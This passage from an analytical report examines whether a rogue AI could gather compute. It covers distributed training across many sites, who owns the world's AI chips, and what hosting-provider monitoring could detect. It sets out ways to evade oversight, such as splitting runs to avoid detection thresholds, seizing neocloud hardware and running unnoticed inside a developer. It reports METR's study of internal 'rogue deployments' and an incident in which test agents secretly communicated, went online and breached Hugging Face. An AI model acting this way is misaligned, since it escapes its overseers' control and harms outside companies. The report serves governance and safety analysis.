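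*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a paper on what these methods mean for regulation, draws a more hopeful conclusion about DiLoCo from the same experiments. It stresses that DiLoCo sometimes beat ordinary training and that it improved as models grew. Both readings can be right, since the loss may rise with the number of sites and fall with the size of the model. Nobody has published a test with a hundred sites and a frontier-sized model, the case that would matter most here.

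The best recent evidence on the quality of models trained across many sites comes from Google. In the original DiLoCo, every site must wait for the slowest one at each round. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each site trains continuously, while a central program collects fragments of the model from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back the merged result. With eight groups of chips, models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones, and training them took roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth.

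Douillard and colleagues also simulated a system of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails about every 26 seconds. The chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that carries on without the failed parts. The real experiments used only about a thousand chips, so they don't show what happens to a model trained on a million. But the design would suit a rogue AI whose hardware keeps changing, because training can use different generations of chip, add sites partway through, and continue if an operator shuts one down. In one test, training took 38% less time when the number of groups rose from four to 16 for part of the run.

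### The record of training over the internet

The largest well-documented training run over ordinary internet connections produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a system that anyone with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join or leave at will. At least 70 participants contributed, though no round used updates from more than 20. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged compressed updates. Participants sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each, which made the updates more than 146 times smaller. They added the remainder to their next update so that small changes were eventually included.

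Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds a round, which left the chips computing 94.5% of the time. That figure may be too high for a participant with a single ordinary connection. Under the published settings, each compressed update would be about 2 GB. Sending one update and fetching 19 others would take over 12 minutes at the stated limits of 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads, so the participants presumably had faster links or several each. With a single link at the stated limits, the chips would still have been computing about 60% of the time.

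The table compares the main runs. The compute figures assume the usual six FLOP per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (internet) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 |
| Consilience (internet) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
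| Covenant-72B (internet) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 70B (data centre) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |
| Leading model of 2026 (data centre) | | | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | |

Covenant-72B matches Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, although it trained on about half as much text. This suggests that slow links did not severely impair it. The comparison is imperfect because the two models learned from different data and Covenant's developers had nearly three more years of published methods. A leading model of 2026 takes about 2,700 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B did.

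0G Labs (2026), a company that sells decentralised computing, claims to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters over 1-gigabit links in July 2025. Covenant-72B remains the safer benchmark, because parameter counts alone do not show which of the two runs used more compute, and 0G Labs began a public retraining only in March 2026. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), a July 2026 Fair Observer article by an advocate of decentralised training, still treated 72 billion parameters as the record. Its other example was a June run in which Pluralis, a start-up, trained a model with only 8 billion parameters, but on thousands of assorted GPUs, including gaming cards.

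At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. But Epoch estimated that the largest internet training runs to date had used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Covenant-72B, completed a few months later, used no more compute than that. Unless somebody has trained a much larger model without publicity, growth in 2026 has fallen well below the trend.

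Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth would not stop developers from training at frontier scale over the internet, because they could combine existing methods, but that they will struggle to collect enough chips. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, was the largest effort of its kind. A network with its peak speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and AI hardware bought for the same amount could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A rogue AI would not need volunteers if it could rent or steal computers, but it would still have to acquire enough of them.

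Large companies already split training among their own data centres, with much better links. According to Lockwood, Google used *multicluster training* to train Gemini across several sites, and Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs in two data centres about 1,000 km apart, and kept over 96% of the speed of a single site. Distance therefore slows training only slightly when the links are fast. Such a system would be of limited use to an AI in hiding, because each half had about 1,500 GPUs, which is above the size at which detection is uncertain under the draft treaty.

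### Training by trial and error

A rogue AI is more likely to fine-tune the model it already has than to train one from scratch, and fine-tuning can be much easier to split among many sites. Developers improve a model's reasoning mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the weights makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Any site that can run the model can produce attempts, and it only has to send back text and scores.

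Kryś and colleagues note that the model may run 1,000 times for each update to its weights, and that a single Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. But the 1,000-to-one ratio exaggerates how much of the computation can be spread out, because each run produces one token, whereas the update processes all the tokens together. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's reinforcement-learning project with more than 800 machines, generating attempts used four times as much compute as updating the model, so about four-fifths of the work could be done anywhere.

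The scattered machines also need the new weights after each update. They can work with a version that is two to five updates old, which gives the data time to arrive. INTELLECT-2 had 32 billion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights would take less than nine minutes to send over a 1-gigabit link. Kimi K3's weights would take three hours, so 100 updates would mean nearly two weeks of continuous sending to every site. An AI could send only the parts that had changed most, but it would lose some accuracy.

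INTELLECT-2 succeeded more as engineering than as training. Kryś and colleagues cite an evaluation in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They add that the cause may be general weaknesses in reinforcement learning rather than the use of scattered machines.

### What this means for control of compute

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors supply the computers and nobody is in charge. A rogue AI would coordinate its own sites, but it could borrow the methods of decentralised projects, in which machines communicate directly with each other and replace any that drop out. No project has yet removed every central component. If one did, losing any single machine would not stop the training run.

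They also warn about "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud providers so that each part looks too small to matter. This is much more practical when the sites rarely need to synchronise. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates only about once every 38 minutes, and a developer who wanted to avoid attention could make the intervals longer or irregular. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that, if these methods keep scaling, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means.

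That conclusion is too strong for the near future. Low-communication training allows the chips to be spread across many sites but does not reduce the number needed, as Kryś and colleagues emphasise. A frontier run spread over a thousand buildings would still use tens of thousands of chips, and at least as much electricity in total as a run at one site. Each building would be harder to spot, but somebody would still have to buy or rent all the hardware.

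### Ten thousand chips in a hundred rooms

Suppose a rogue AI has 10,000 H100s in a hundred rooms of 100 chips each. It could run 100,000 to 300,000 copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters, as many as if all the chips were in one hall.

An AI split among many sites could also run as many experiments in total as it could at a single site, but each large one would take longer. On Barnett's trend, the experiments for a typical innovation of 2028 would take 12 days on 1,000 H100s, but nearly four months on the 100 in one room. A hundred rooms could run a hundred such experiments at once. The AI would lose nothing if it had a hundred independent ideas to test, but it would be seriously slowed if each experiment depended on the result of the last. To shorten an experiment, the AI could spread it over ten rooms with DiLoCo, but the result might not hold for ordinary training.

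Splitting the work among many sites would slow the training of a new model most. At 35% of full speed, 10,000 H100s in one place perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a little under a fortieth of what a leading model of 2026 takes. If a hundred sites need 2.5 times as much compute for the same result, the scattered chips' work would be equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one place, or about a hundredth of what the leading model takes. That is still within the range Epoch AI gives for training GPT-4o. The shortage of chips therefore limits the AI far more than the distance between them.

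Memory sets another limit, because DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model at every site. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's records. A room of 100 H100s has 8 TB of memory, enough to train a model of about 500 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so training it would take about 560 H100s at each site. For this reason, one of the responses Barnett discusses is a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters. An AI could avoid needing a full copy at each site by dividing the model itself among sites. Pluralis has done this by compressing the data that passes between layers up to a hundredfold, but only with models of about 8 billion parameters.

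| Work | What one site must hold | Loss from spreading out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | The model: three eight-chip machines for Kimi K3 | Almost none |
| Independent experiments | One experiment | Almost none in total output; large ones take longer |
| One copy in a long-distance pipeline | Part of the model | Slower copies; anywhere from little to most of their output |
| Reinforcement learning | The model, plus one cluster able to update it | Small for the four-fifths spent on attempts; delays in sending new weights |
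| Training from scratch | The model with all its training data structures | About 1.5 times the compute for 8 sites, perhaps 2.5 times for 100 |

A rogue AI could therefore spread most of the research it might do across many small sites with little disadvantage. It would have a strong reason to gather its chips in one place only if it wanted to train a very large model or needed the result of a large experiment quickly.

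## Who holds the world's AI compute and how a rogue AI might come to use it

Ten thousand H100s would be a large cluster for an AI in hiding, but only about 0.05% of the world's supply. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined performance of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). How hard it would be for a rogue AI to get 10,000 of them depends on who holds the chips and whether the AI starts inside one of the companies that use them.

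### The size of the stock

Some of those 20 million were not yet running, because new chips take weeks or months to install. If the average delay is three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it is six months.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their top speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an H100, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit leaves out memory, so two clusters with the same H100-equivalent total may be able to run different numbers of copies of an AI. The totals are also estimates, based on company accounts and industry analysts' work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the Nvidia figures as the most certain and those for Amazon's own chips as the least certain.

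The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected similar growth for 2026. If that is right, about 48 million H100-equivalents will be running by the end of the year.

### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents and Meta 2.3 million. All Chinese companies together had about 1.16 million, according to New York Times figures quoted in the newsletter post *Weekly: Visualising the AI buildout*. Epoch AI's estimates for China leave out smuggled chips, so China's true total is probably higher.

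The companies that build the leading AI models often do not own the hardware they use. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power each developer was using in December 2025, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | Google |
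| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million | SpaceXAI |

Together these five were using about 6.1 million, a little under 40% of the 16 million in operation. The rest ran smaller companies' models, open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

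Several companies may stand between a chip and the person using it. Microsoft rents some hardware from smaller providers and rents it out again to its own customers. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceXAI, a competitor. The fourth premise of the compute argument is that the people who run the sites can detect a rogue AI and stop it. These abilities may be split between companies, because the owner can switch a machine off but often only the tenant knows what should be running on it.

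### Where the chips are

Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its location. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, which houses much of Anthropic's compute, had around 500,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 and its neighbour Colossus 2 had about 550,000 between them. Each of these two totals was only about 3% of the compute then in operation. SpaceXAI is aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, but that would still be about 3% of the world's total if the total triples this year.

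Nobody outside the industry knows where all of the remainder is. Epoch AI records the location of many large AI data centres, but these account for a minority of the world's AI compute. Its figures on who owns compute don't show where it is, since an American company may well keep its chips in another country.

These totals cover only chips made for AI, and gaming cards could add a good deal to them. By Nvidia's specifications, an RTX 4090 does about a third as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so ten million of these cards would add about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the AI compute in operation. But a single card cannot hold a leading model, and cards in different homes are connected only by slow links. The most useful chips for an AI that needs thousands of copies of a large model are therefore in data centres of some kind.

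### The neoclouds in November 2026

Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The best known are CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN. Neoclouds hold at most roughly 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The five hyperscalers hold 71% of the total, which leaves 5.8 million. Subtracting the chips held by Chinese companies and SpaceXAI leaves about 4 million for the neoclouds and every other owner in the world.

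CoreWeave has since become very large. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, according to International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Tumbles as Jensen Huang Exit Rattles Nvidia-Backed Neoclouds* (2026). That would pay for about 830,000 H100s running day and night at $2 an hour each, or about 640,000 at $2.60, which allows for the 30% rise in rental prices that Epoch AI reports for this year. These figures are only a rough guide to CoreWeave's capacity, since its long contracts and newer chips are priced differently.

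The neoclouds are growing quickly but depend on borrowed money. CoreWeave planned to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, about three times the revenue it expected. Nvidia, which sells the neoclouds their chips, has also invested in several of them and guaranteed some of their financing. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, investors doubted that this support would continue. *Warnung von Steve Eisman* (Schmal, 2026) reports that CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost over half their market value in three months. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, and both companies' shares rose by at least 20% that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*.

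Even before the turmoil at Nvidia, the research firm Gartner had predicted that four in five neoclouds could fail or be taken over by 2030, Patrick Kulp reports for IT Brew. Banks' data imply a 4.8% chance that a neocloud defaults within a year. Customers still struggle to find spare chips, so a lack of demand is not the problem. The analysts Kulp interviewed expect a failed neocloud's chips to go to new owners and stay in use.

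Such sales could make containment easier if hyperscalers bought the hardware, because fewer companies would need to watch for a rogue AI, or harder if many small buyers did. Either way, a government that had listed every large owner of AI chips in 2026 would have to keep updating the list. A company in financial trouble may also have less to spend on security, although none of these reports describes one that has cut its security spending.

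### What a small share amounts to

A rogue AI's possible holdings look negligible as percentages, so it is more useful to count them in chips. The rent in the table assumes $2 per chip per hour.

| Share of the world's running AI compute | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents, end of 2026 if the stock triples | Yearly rent for the 2025 amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,600 | 4,800 | $28 million |
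| 0.1% | 16,000 | 48,000 | $280 million |
| 1% | 160,000 | 480,000 | $2.8 billion |
| 5% | 800,000 | 2.4 million | $14 billion |

If each chip ran 10 to 30 copies of a rogue AI, 0.01% of the world's AI compute would run 16,000 to 48,000 copies, enough to match the workforce behind recent progress in AI. With 1%, the AI could train a leading model of 2026 from scratch in about nine months, if the chips reached 35% of full speed. The same training would take more than seven years with 0.1%.

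Limiting a rogue AI to a small share of the world's compute is fairly reassuring if the research requires a new frontier model, but much less so if the research is mostly thinking. The limit also becomes less reassuring as the world builds more chips, because the same share amounts to more compute. But if an AI added nothing to its 1,600 chips through 2026, its share would fall from 0.01% to about 0.003% while its opponents' hardware tripled.

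A rogue AI that paid to rent 16,000 chips would also need an income of $280 million a year. Renting 160,000 would cost the equivalent of more than a fifth of CoreWeave's expected revenue for 2026, which would make the AI one of the industry's most important customers.

### Inside the developer's own data centres

An AI still inside the company that built it is already surrounded by chips. The best evidence on whether it could misuse them comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In the spring of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to non-public information about how the companies used them. Its *Progress Report* (2026) mainly found that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal 'rogue deployment'", METR's term for a set of agents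 that run on their own without people knowing.

METR placed one of its researchers, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks and asked him to imagine he was a malicious version of Anthropic's model Claude. According to 80,000 Hours, he found that a model might manage to set up enough computing power to run about one copy of an existing frontier model. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that would be 24 H100s. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 70,000 times as many at the end of 2025.

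The motive METR had in mind was also modest. Developers train models to complete tasks and usually limit the compute available for each task, so a model may look for more to finish its work. In one test, a Claude model found that the account it was supposed to use had run out of credit, and it used a different AI model instead. This behaviour doesn't require a model to want to overpower humanity, but a habit of collecting extra compute would be much more worrying in a model that did.

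METR did not think the agents could keep a rogue deployment going against a serious effort to find it. The agents made obvious mistakes and gave incoherent excuses. When METR showed Anthropic's best internal models 32 strategies for defeating its monitoring, half good and half bad, the models did little better than chance at telling the good ones from the bad. Rein estimated that a model that took enough actions to achieve anything significant would be caught within days, or at most weeks.

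These limits come more from the models' poor judgement than from a shortage of hardware, so they could disappear as models improve. Only Anthropic had a METR researcher working inside it, so the study has a narrower basis than "four companies" suggests. METR planned to repeat the exercise later in 2026.

### Whose hardware the Hugging Face agents used

Two months after METR's study, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened. The company was giving its models hacking problems, with fewer safeguards than it uses for its products. It intended the agents to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways to communicate with one another and get online, then searched other companies' systems for solutions. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber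 breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

The agents were running in OpenAI's internal evaluation environment, on hardware that OpenAI controlled but a cloud company probably owned, since OpenAI rents almost everything it uses. They took data and passwords from Hugging Face's machines, but the models kept running at OpenAI. The agents therefore attacked an outside company from inside OpenAI, and did not escape with their weights to run on other hardware.

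It does show that agents can gain computing power without adding chips. OpenAI had given each agent compute for its own task. By sharing discoveries and dividing up the work, the agents combined compute that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They were not very well organised and sometimes got in each other's way. But a company that looked only for missing or unexplained chips would have found nothing wrong, because it had started every run itself.

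OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. An agent left the earliest known unauthorised message on 12 May. One team noticed some of the agents' messages and internet use later that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents and begin stopping the tests. By then the agents had been active on other companies' systems for about ten days, which is within Rein's "days, or at most weeks", but nearly ten weeks had passed since the earliest known message.

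The agents were trying to pass a test, and many of them already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed it would not be accepted. They were out of control for a time but had no lasting ambition of their own. If they had wanted to hide, they might have done less damage and gone unnoticed for longer, or they might have been caught sooner, if METR is right about how badly models hide things.

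### On outside hardware

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote in September 2026 that neoclouds "have limited cybersecurity", and that when agents next succeed in going rogue, "they'll try taking over a neocloud to run more copies". Asianet Newsable reports that he urged neoclouds to improve their defences and asked companies with strong cybersecurity models to help them.

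His post was a short warning without evidence, but a large customer has made a similar complaint. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, said in November that some "top" neoclouds didn't understand the basics of keeping customers' work separate or physically protecting a data centre. He thought only one of those he had considered was good enough. Evidently not all neoclouds have this weakness. Databricks has chosen Nebius after what Nebius calls a rigorous evaluation, and CoreWeave lists several layers of protection.

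A rogue AI could gain a lot of compute by breaking into a neocloud. One per cent of CoreWeave's hardware would be 6,000 to 8,000 H100s, on the rough estimate from its revenue. Using the chips for months would be harder than breaking in, because chips are scarce, so customers are paying for most of them and would complain if they stopped working. An intruder could more easily do a great deal of harm in a weekend than carry out a long research programme.

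The 2024 forum discussion that produced the estimate for long-distance pipelines was mainly about how much hardware self-copying AIs could keep. One participant argued that the more work these AIs did, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. The same person thought it would be hard to stop AIs from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on compute.

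Another participant answered that AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to eliminate, even if the whole world tried. They could operate as dozens or hundreds of independent groups, and governments have seldom managed to destroy every part of an insurgency or a network of hackers. But the participant did not expect rogue AIs to claim 5% of all GPUs, or to compete with a well-funded company. The world could deny them most of the supply, and their position would get worse as people took more care over who received new chips.

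These positions disagree less than they appear to. To be hard to eliminate, an AI needs only to keep running on a few machines somewhere, while 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI was using. Nearly all the cases that matter to the compute argument fall between those two amounts. A rogue population with 0.1% of the world's AI compute would be consistent with the second participant's prediction and would still have 16,000 H100-equivalents.

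The comparison with insurgents is better evidence that a rogue AI could survive than that it could do research. Hundreds of groups that avoid contact to stay safe can't easily share results or combine their chips for a large experiment. If they worked together more closely, investigators who found one group would learn more about the others. A rogue AI might therefore have to choose between being hard to destroy and being good at research.

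### On hardware that people or a state provide

An AI would not need to steal or rent compute if somebody gave it a place to run. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative version of the forecast *AI 2027*, relies heavily on people doing this. In the scenario, a company releases an open-weight model in mid-2026 that can copy itself across the cloud without human help. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others release it on purpose with instructions and some starting money. The AIs spend most of what they earn on more compute.

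The scenario has about 100,000 instances by November 2026. About 70% of them are trying to make money, 20% are engaged in cyberwarfare with resources from states, 7% have miscellaneous aims, and 3% are trying to cause destruction. Many still send their earnings to the people who launched them. They are called rogue in the scenario because nobody can control them any longer, but an AI that faithfully earns money for its owner is not pursuing its own goals.

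Running 100,000 instances could take a small or a large part of the world's AI chips, depending on how efficiently the instances share them. If they shared chips efficiently, a model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3 would need 3,300 to 10,000 H100s, or 0.02 to 0.06% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If every instance had its own three machines, they would need 2.4 million H100s, or 15%. AIs that belonged to thousands of different people would need closer to the higher figure unless they used much smaller models or bought access to a shared one. So a single coordinated AI could reach 100,000 instances more easily than the many independent AIs the scenario describes.

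It is now November 2026, and nothing like this is publicly known to have happened. Nobody has published a count of rogue AIs, so a hidden population is possible, but 100,000 of them hacking and earning money would be hard to overlook. The release of Kimi K3's weights in July arguably met one of the scenario's conditions, but the year's best-known incident involved a private model in its developer's own tests. Sutskever was making a prediction when he wrote about agents taking over a neocloud to run more copies.

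The scenario may be wrong about how much money AIs can earn. Its AI population grows because a typical AI earns more than it costs to run. METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could, and in four attempts it made none. At $2 an hour for each chip, $5,000 would rent the 24 H100s needed for Kimi K3 for a little over four days. An AI that earns nothing can survive as long as someone else pays to run it, but it cannot multiply. Four attempts by one model are weak evidence about what later models could earn, so the forecast may be too early rather than simply wrong.

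Even in the scenario, the rogue AIs of late 2026 are far behind the leading laboratories. They can fine-tune themselves and improve the software around them, but they lack the compute for major advances. The author expected "a few million instances at most" of the more capable model that follows.

A state could provide far more hardware than a crowd of enthusiasts. One per cent of what Chinese companies held at the end of 2025 would be 11,600 H100-equivalents, and the hyperscalers have much more that the American government could reach. If a state deliberately ran an AI that later stopped obeying it, foreign governments might know where the data centre was and still be unable to switch it off. The fourth premise would then depend on diplomacy or force. The state could still cut the power, so the AI would depend on the state until it had hardware elsewhere or had made itself too useful to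 shut down.

### Outsiders, insiders and concentration

Concentrated ownership makes compute harder to get for an AI that starts outside the major cloud companies. If the five largest hyperscalers refused to serve it, 71% of the world's compute would be out of its reach. But the remaining 29% came to 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 10,000 of them would be less than 0.2% of that remainder. The five companies could therefore do a lot to prevent a rogue AI from getting 1% of the world's compute, but they could not, by themselves, prevent it from getting the 0.05% that 10,000 H100-equivalents represent.

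For an AI that starts inside a leading developer, the same concentration may be an advantage. One per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100-equivalents, more than 0.1% of the world's stock. An outsider would have to pay $300 million a year to rent that much, while an AI inside the company would pay nothing. The company that owned the hardware would just see one of its largest customers using chips it had rented. One participant in the 2024 discussion said that an AI too clumsy to survive on its own might still do serious harm with the permissions its developer had given it.

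However, an insider depends on a single organisation. Rein's imagined deployment and the Hugging Face agents each ran where one company could stop everything once it understood what was happening. Even an AI that secretly controlled all of OpenAI's compute would have had only about 11% of the world's total. Other companies, some with comparable models, would have had the rest.

That last protection could weaken. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025, and that their compute has been growing faster than the world's total. If they started at 20% and continued to quadruple their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. Epoch AI presents this as a simple illustration and doubts that such growth can last without dramatic changes in the economy. If it did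 last, an AI shut out of both companies would have only about a fifth of the world's compute left to use, and an AI that controlled both would have more than everyone else combined.

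## What monitoring of hosting providers could see and stop

A rogue AI that rents its chips is the customer of a company that keeps records, sends bills and can turn the machines off. The fourth premise of the compute argument is that such a company could detect the AI and stop it. Providers already suspend accounts for fraud or unpaid bills, so stopping the AI is easier than detecting it. Most forms of compute monitoring were proposed to catch companies that train very large models, but a rogue AI may only need to run one.

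### Why compute is easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models:

- It is detectable. Large-scale AI work often takes thousands of specialised chips, which occupy big buildings and use a lot of electricity.
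- It is excludable. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can keep other people from using it. Nobody can do that with a set of weights once copies are in circulation.
- It is quantifiable. Anyone with access to a cluster can count the chips, look up their speed and work out how many operations they could have performed.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. Only a few companies design the chips, manufacture them or build the machines that manufacturing requires.

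Only some of this applies to a rogue AI. Large computing operations are easier to detect than small ones, and one copy of the AI might need only a few machines. A provider can count a customer's chips and cut off access as easily for eight chips as for 80,000. The concentrated supply chain lets governments influence who gets new chips, but it doesn't help them control the millions already in use.

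### What a hosting provider does and knows

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that hosting providers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. It describes four roles for providers.

Securing a data centre means protecting its building, hardware and network. Good security could stop an AI from taking over another company's chips or copying its own weights out of its developer's data centre. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider and customer can together withstand most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not experts such as state-backed hackers.

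Hosting providers already keep records of who used which hardware and when, because they need them for billing. These records rarely prevent an attack, but investigators can use them afterwards to find the customer responsible. The 2023 LessWrong proposal to trace an attack to a rack and ban the model running there would depend on such records.

Verifying means actively checking that customers are who they say they are and are doing what they say. Enforcing means limiting or cutting off their access. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider might, for example, disable a "computer worm-like AI system", which is close to a rogue AI. They rate cutting off an account as highly feasible. Cutting off a particular model wherever it runs is not currently possible, because the provider would have to look inside its customers' code or data to find the copies.

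The table shows what information providers have for these roles, according to Heim and colleagues' interviews and reading of privacy policies.

| Data | Do providers collect it? | What it could show about a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details | Yes | Whether a real person or company is behind the account |
| Type of hardware rented, hours used | Yes | How much compute the AI has |
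| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Whether it is probably training or running a model |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | The same, more precisely |
| Code, data and model | No | Which model is running and what it is working on |

The missing information in the last row would matter most. An AI designing a weapon and a drug company's AI designing a medicine could rent the same chips, pay the same bills and use the same amount of electricity. They would differ in what their copies write, but providers set up their systems so that they cannot read it, because few companies would otherwise trust them with confidential work.

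### How ready the mechanisms are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), in need of research, and speculative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) instead describes six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle show by itself whether a country was keeping to an agreement on AI.

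| Mechanism | What it measures | Rating in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Nearest layer in Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer check | Who the customer is | Near-term | None |
| Report of large customers | Hardware rented and hours used | Billing records are usable now | None, though other layers could check the reports |
| Usage patterns | Power, network traffic, chip activity | Usable now with cooperative customers, near-term with others | Network taps and sensors, which still have unsolved technical problems |
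| Chip register | Who has each chip | Near-term | None |
| Location verification | Where each chip is | Near-term in software; secure hardware versions need research | None |
| Hardware attestation | What software a chip is running | Needs research | Security features in chips: some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |

### Checking who the customer is

A bank may investigate who ultimately owns a risky company that is opening an account. Heim and colleagues think hosting providers could do the same for anyone who wants enough hardware to train a frontier model. Few customers want that much hardware, and there are far fewer companies that can supply it than there are banks.

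This check is better suited to stopping a rogue AI than most of the others, even though its designers had human customers in mind. An AI has no passport and cannot legally own a company. If providers verified who was behind every large account, an AI could become a large customer only with a person's help, and that person might refuse or tell someone.

Monitoring hosting providers would do little about an AI already operating inside a legitimate customer's systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from hardware that OpenAI was entitled to use, so checking OpenAI's identity would not have revealed a problem. The scheme also leaves out companies that sell access to ready-made models, since Heim and colleagues count only companies that rent out hardware. Bollinger and colleagues worry about an agent that pays for access to a model under a pseudonym. To catch that agent, the company selling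 access would have to check its own customers.

### A reporting threshold and 1,000 chips

Governments could require providers to report customers whose use of compute passes a threshold. Officials could then total a customer's use across several providers, which no provider can do alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold. Providers could do this with billing records alone, without seeing the customer's code.

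A rogue AI that rented 1,000 H100s and used them only for inference could run 10,000 to 30,000 copies of itself. The table compares this rental with three thresholds that governments have used.

| Threshold | What counts | The rogue AI's amount |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ FLOP | Operations used to train a model | 0 |
| US executive order of 2023: 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast links | Speed of one cluster | 10¹⁸ |
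| US export rule of November 2026: 12 million units of "total processing performance" | Compute provided to companies from certain countries | 16 million, but only if the customer is such a company |

Running this AI would never reach the EU threshold, because inference doesn't count towards it, however long it continues. The American order, which is no longer in force, called for providers to report clusters about 100 times as fast as this one.

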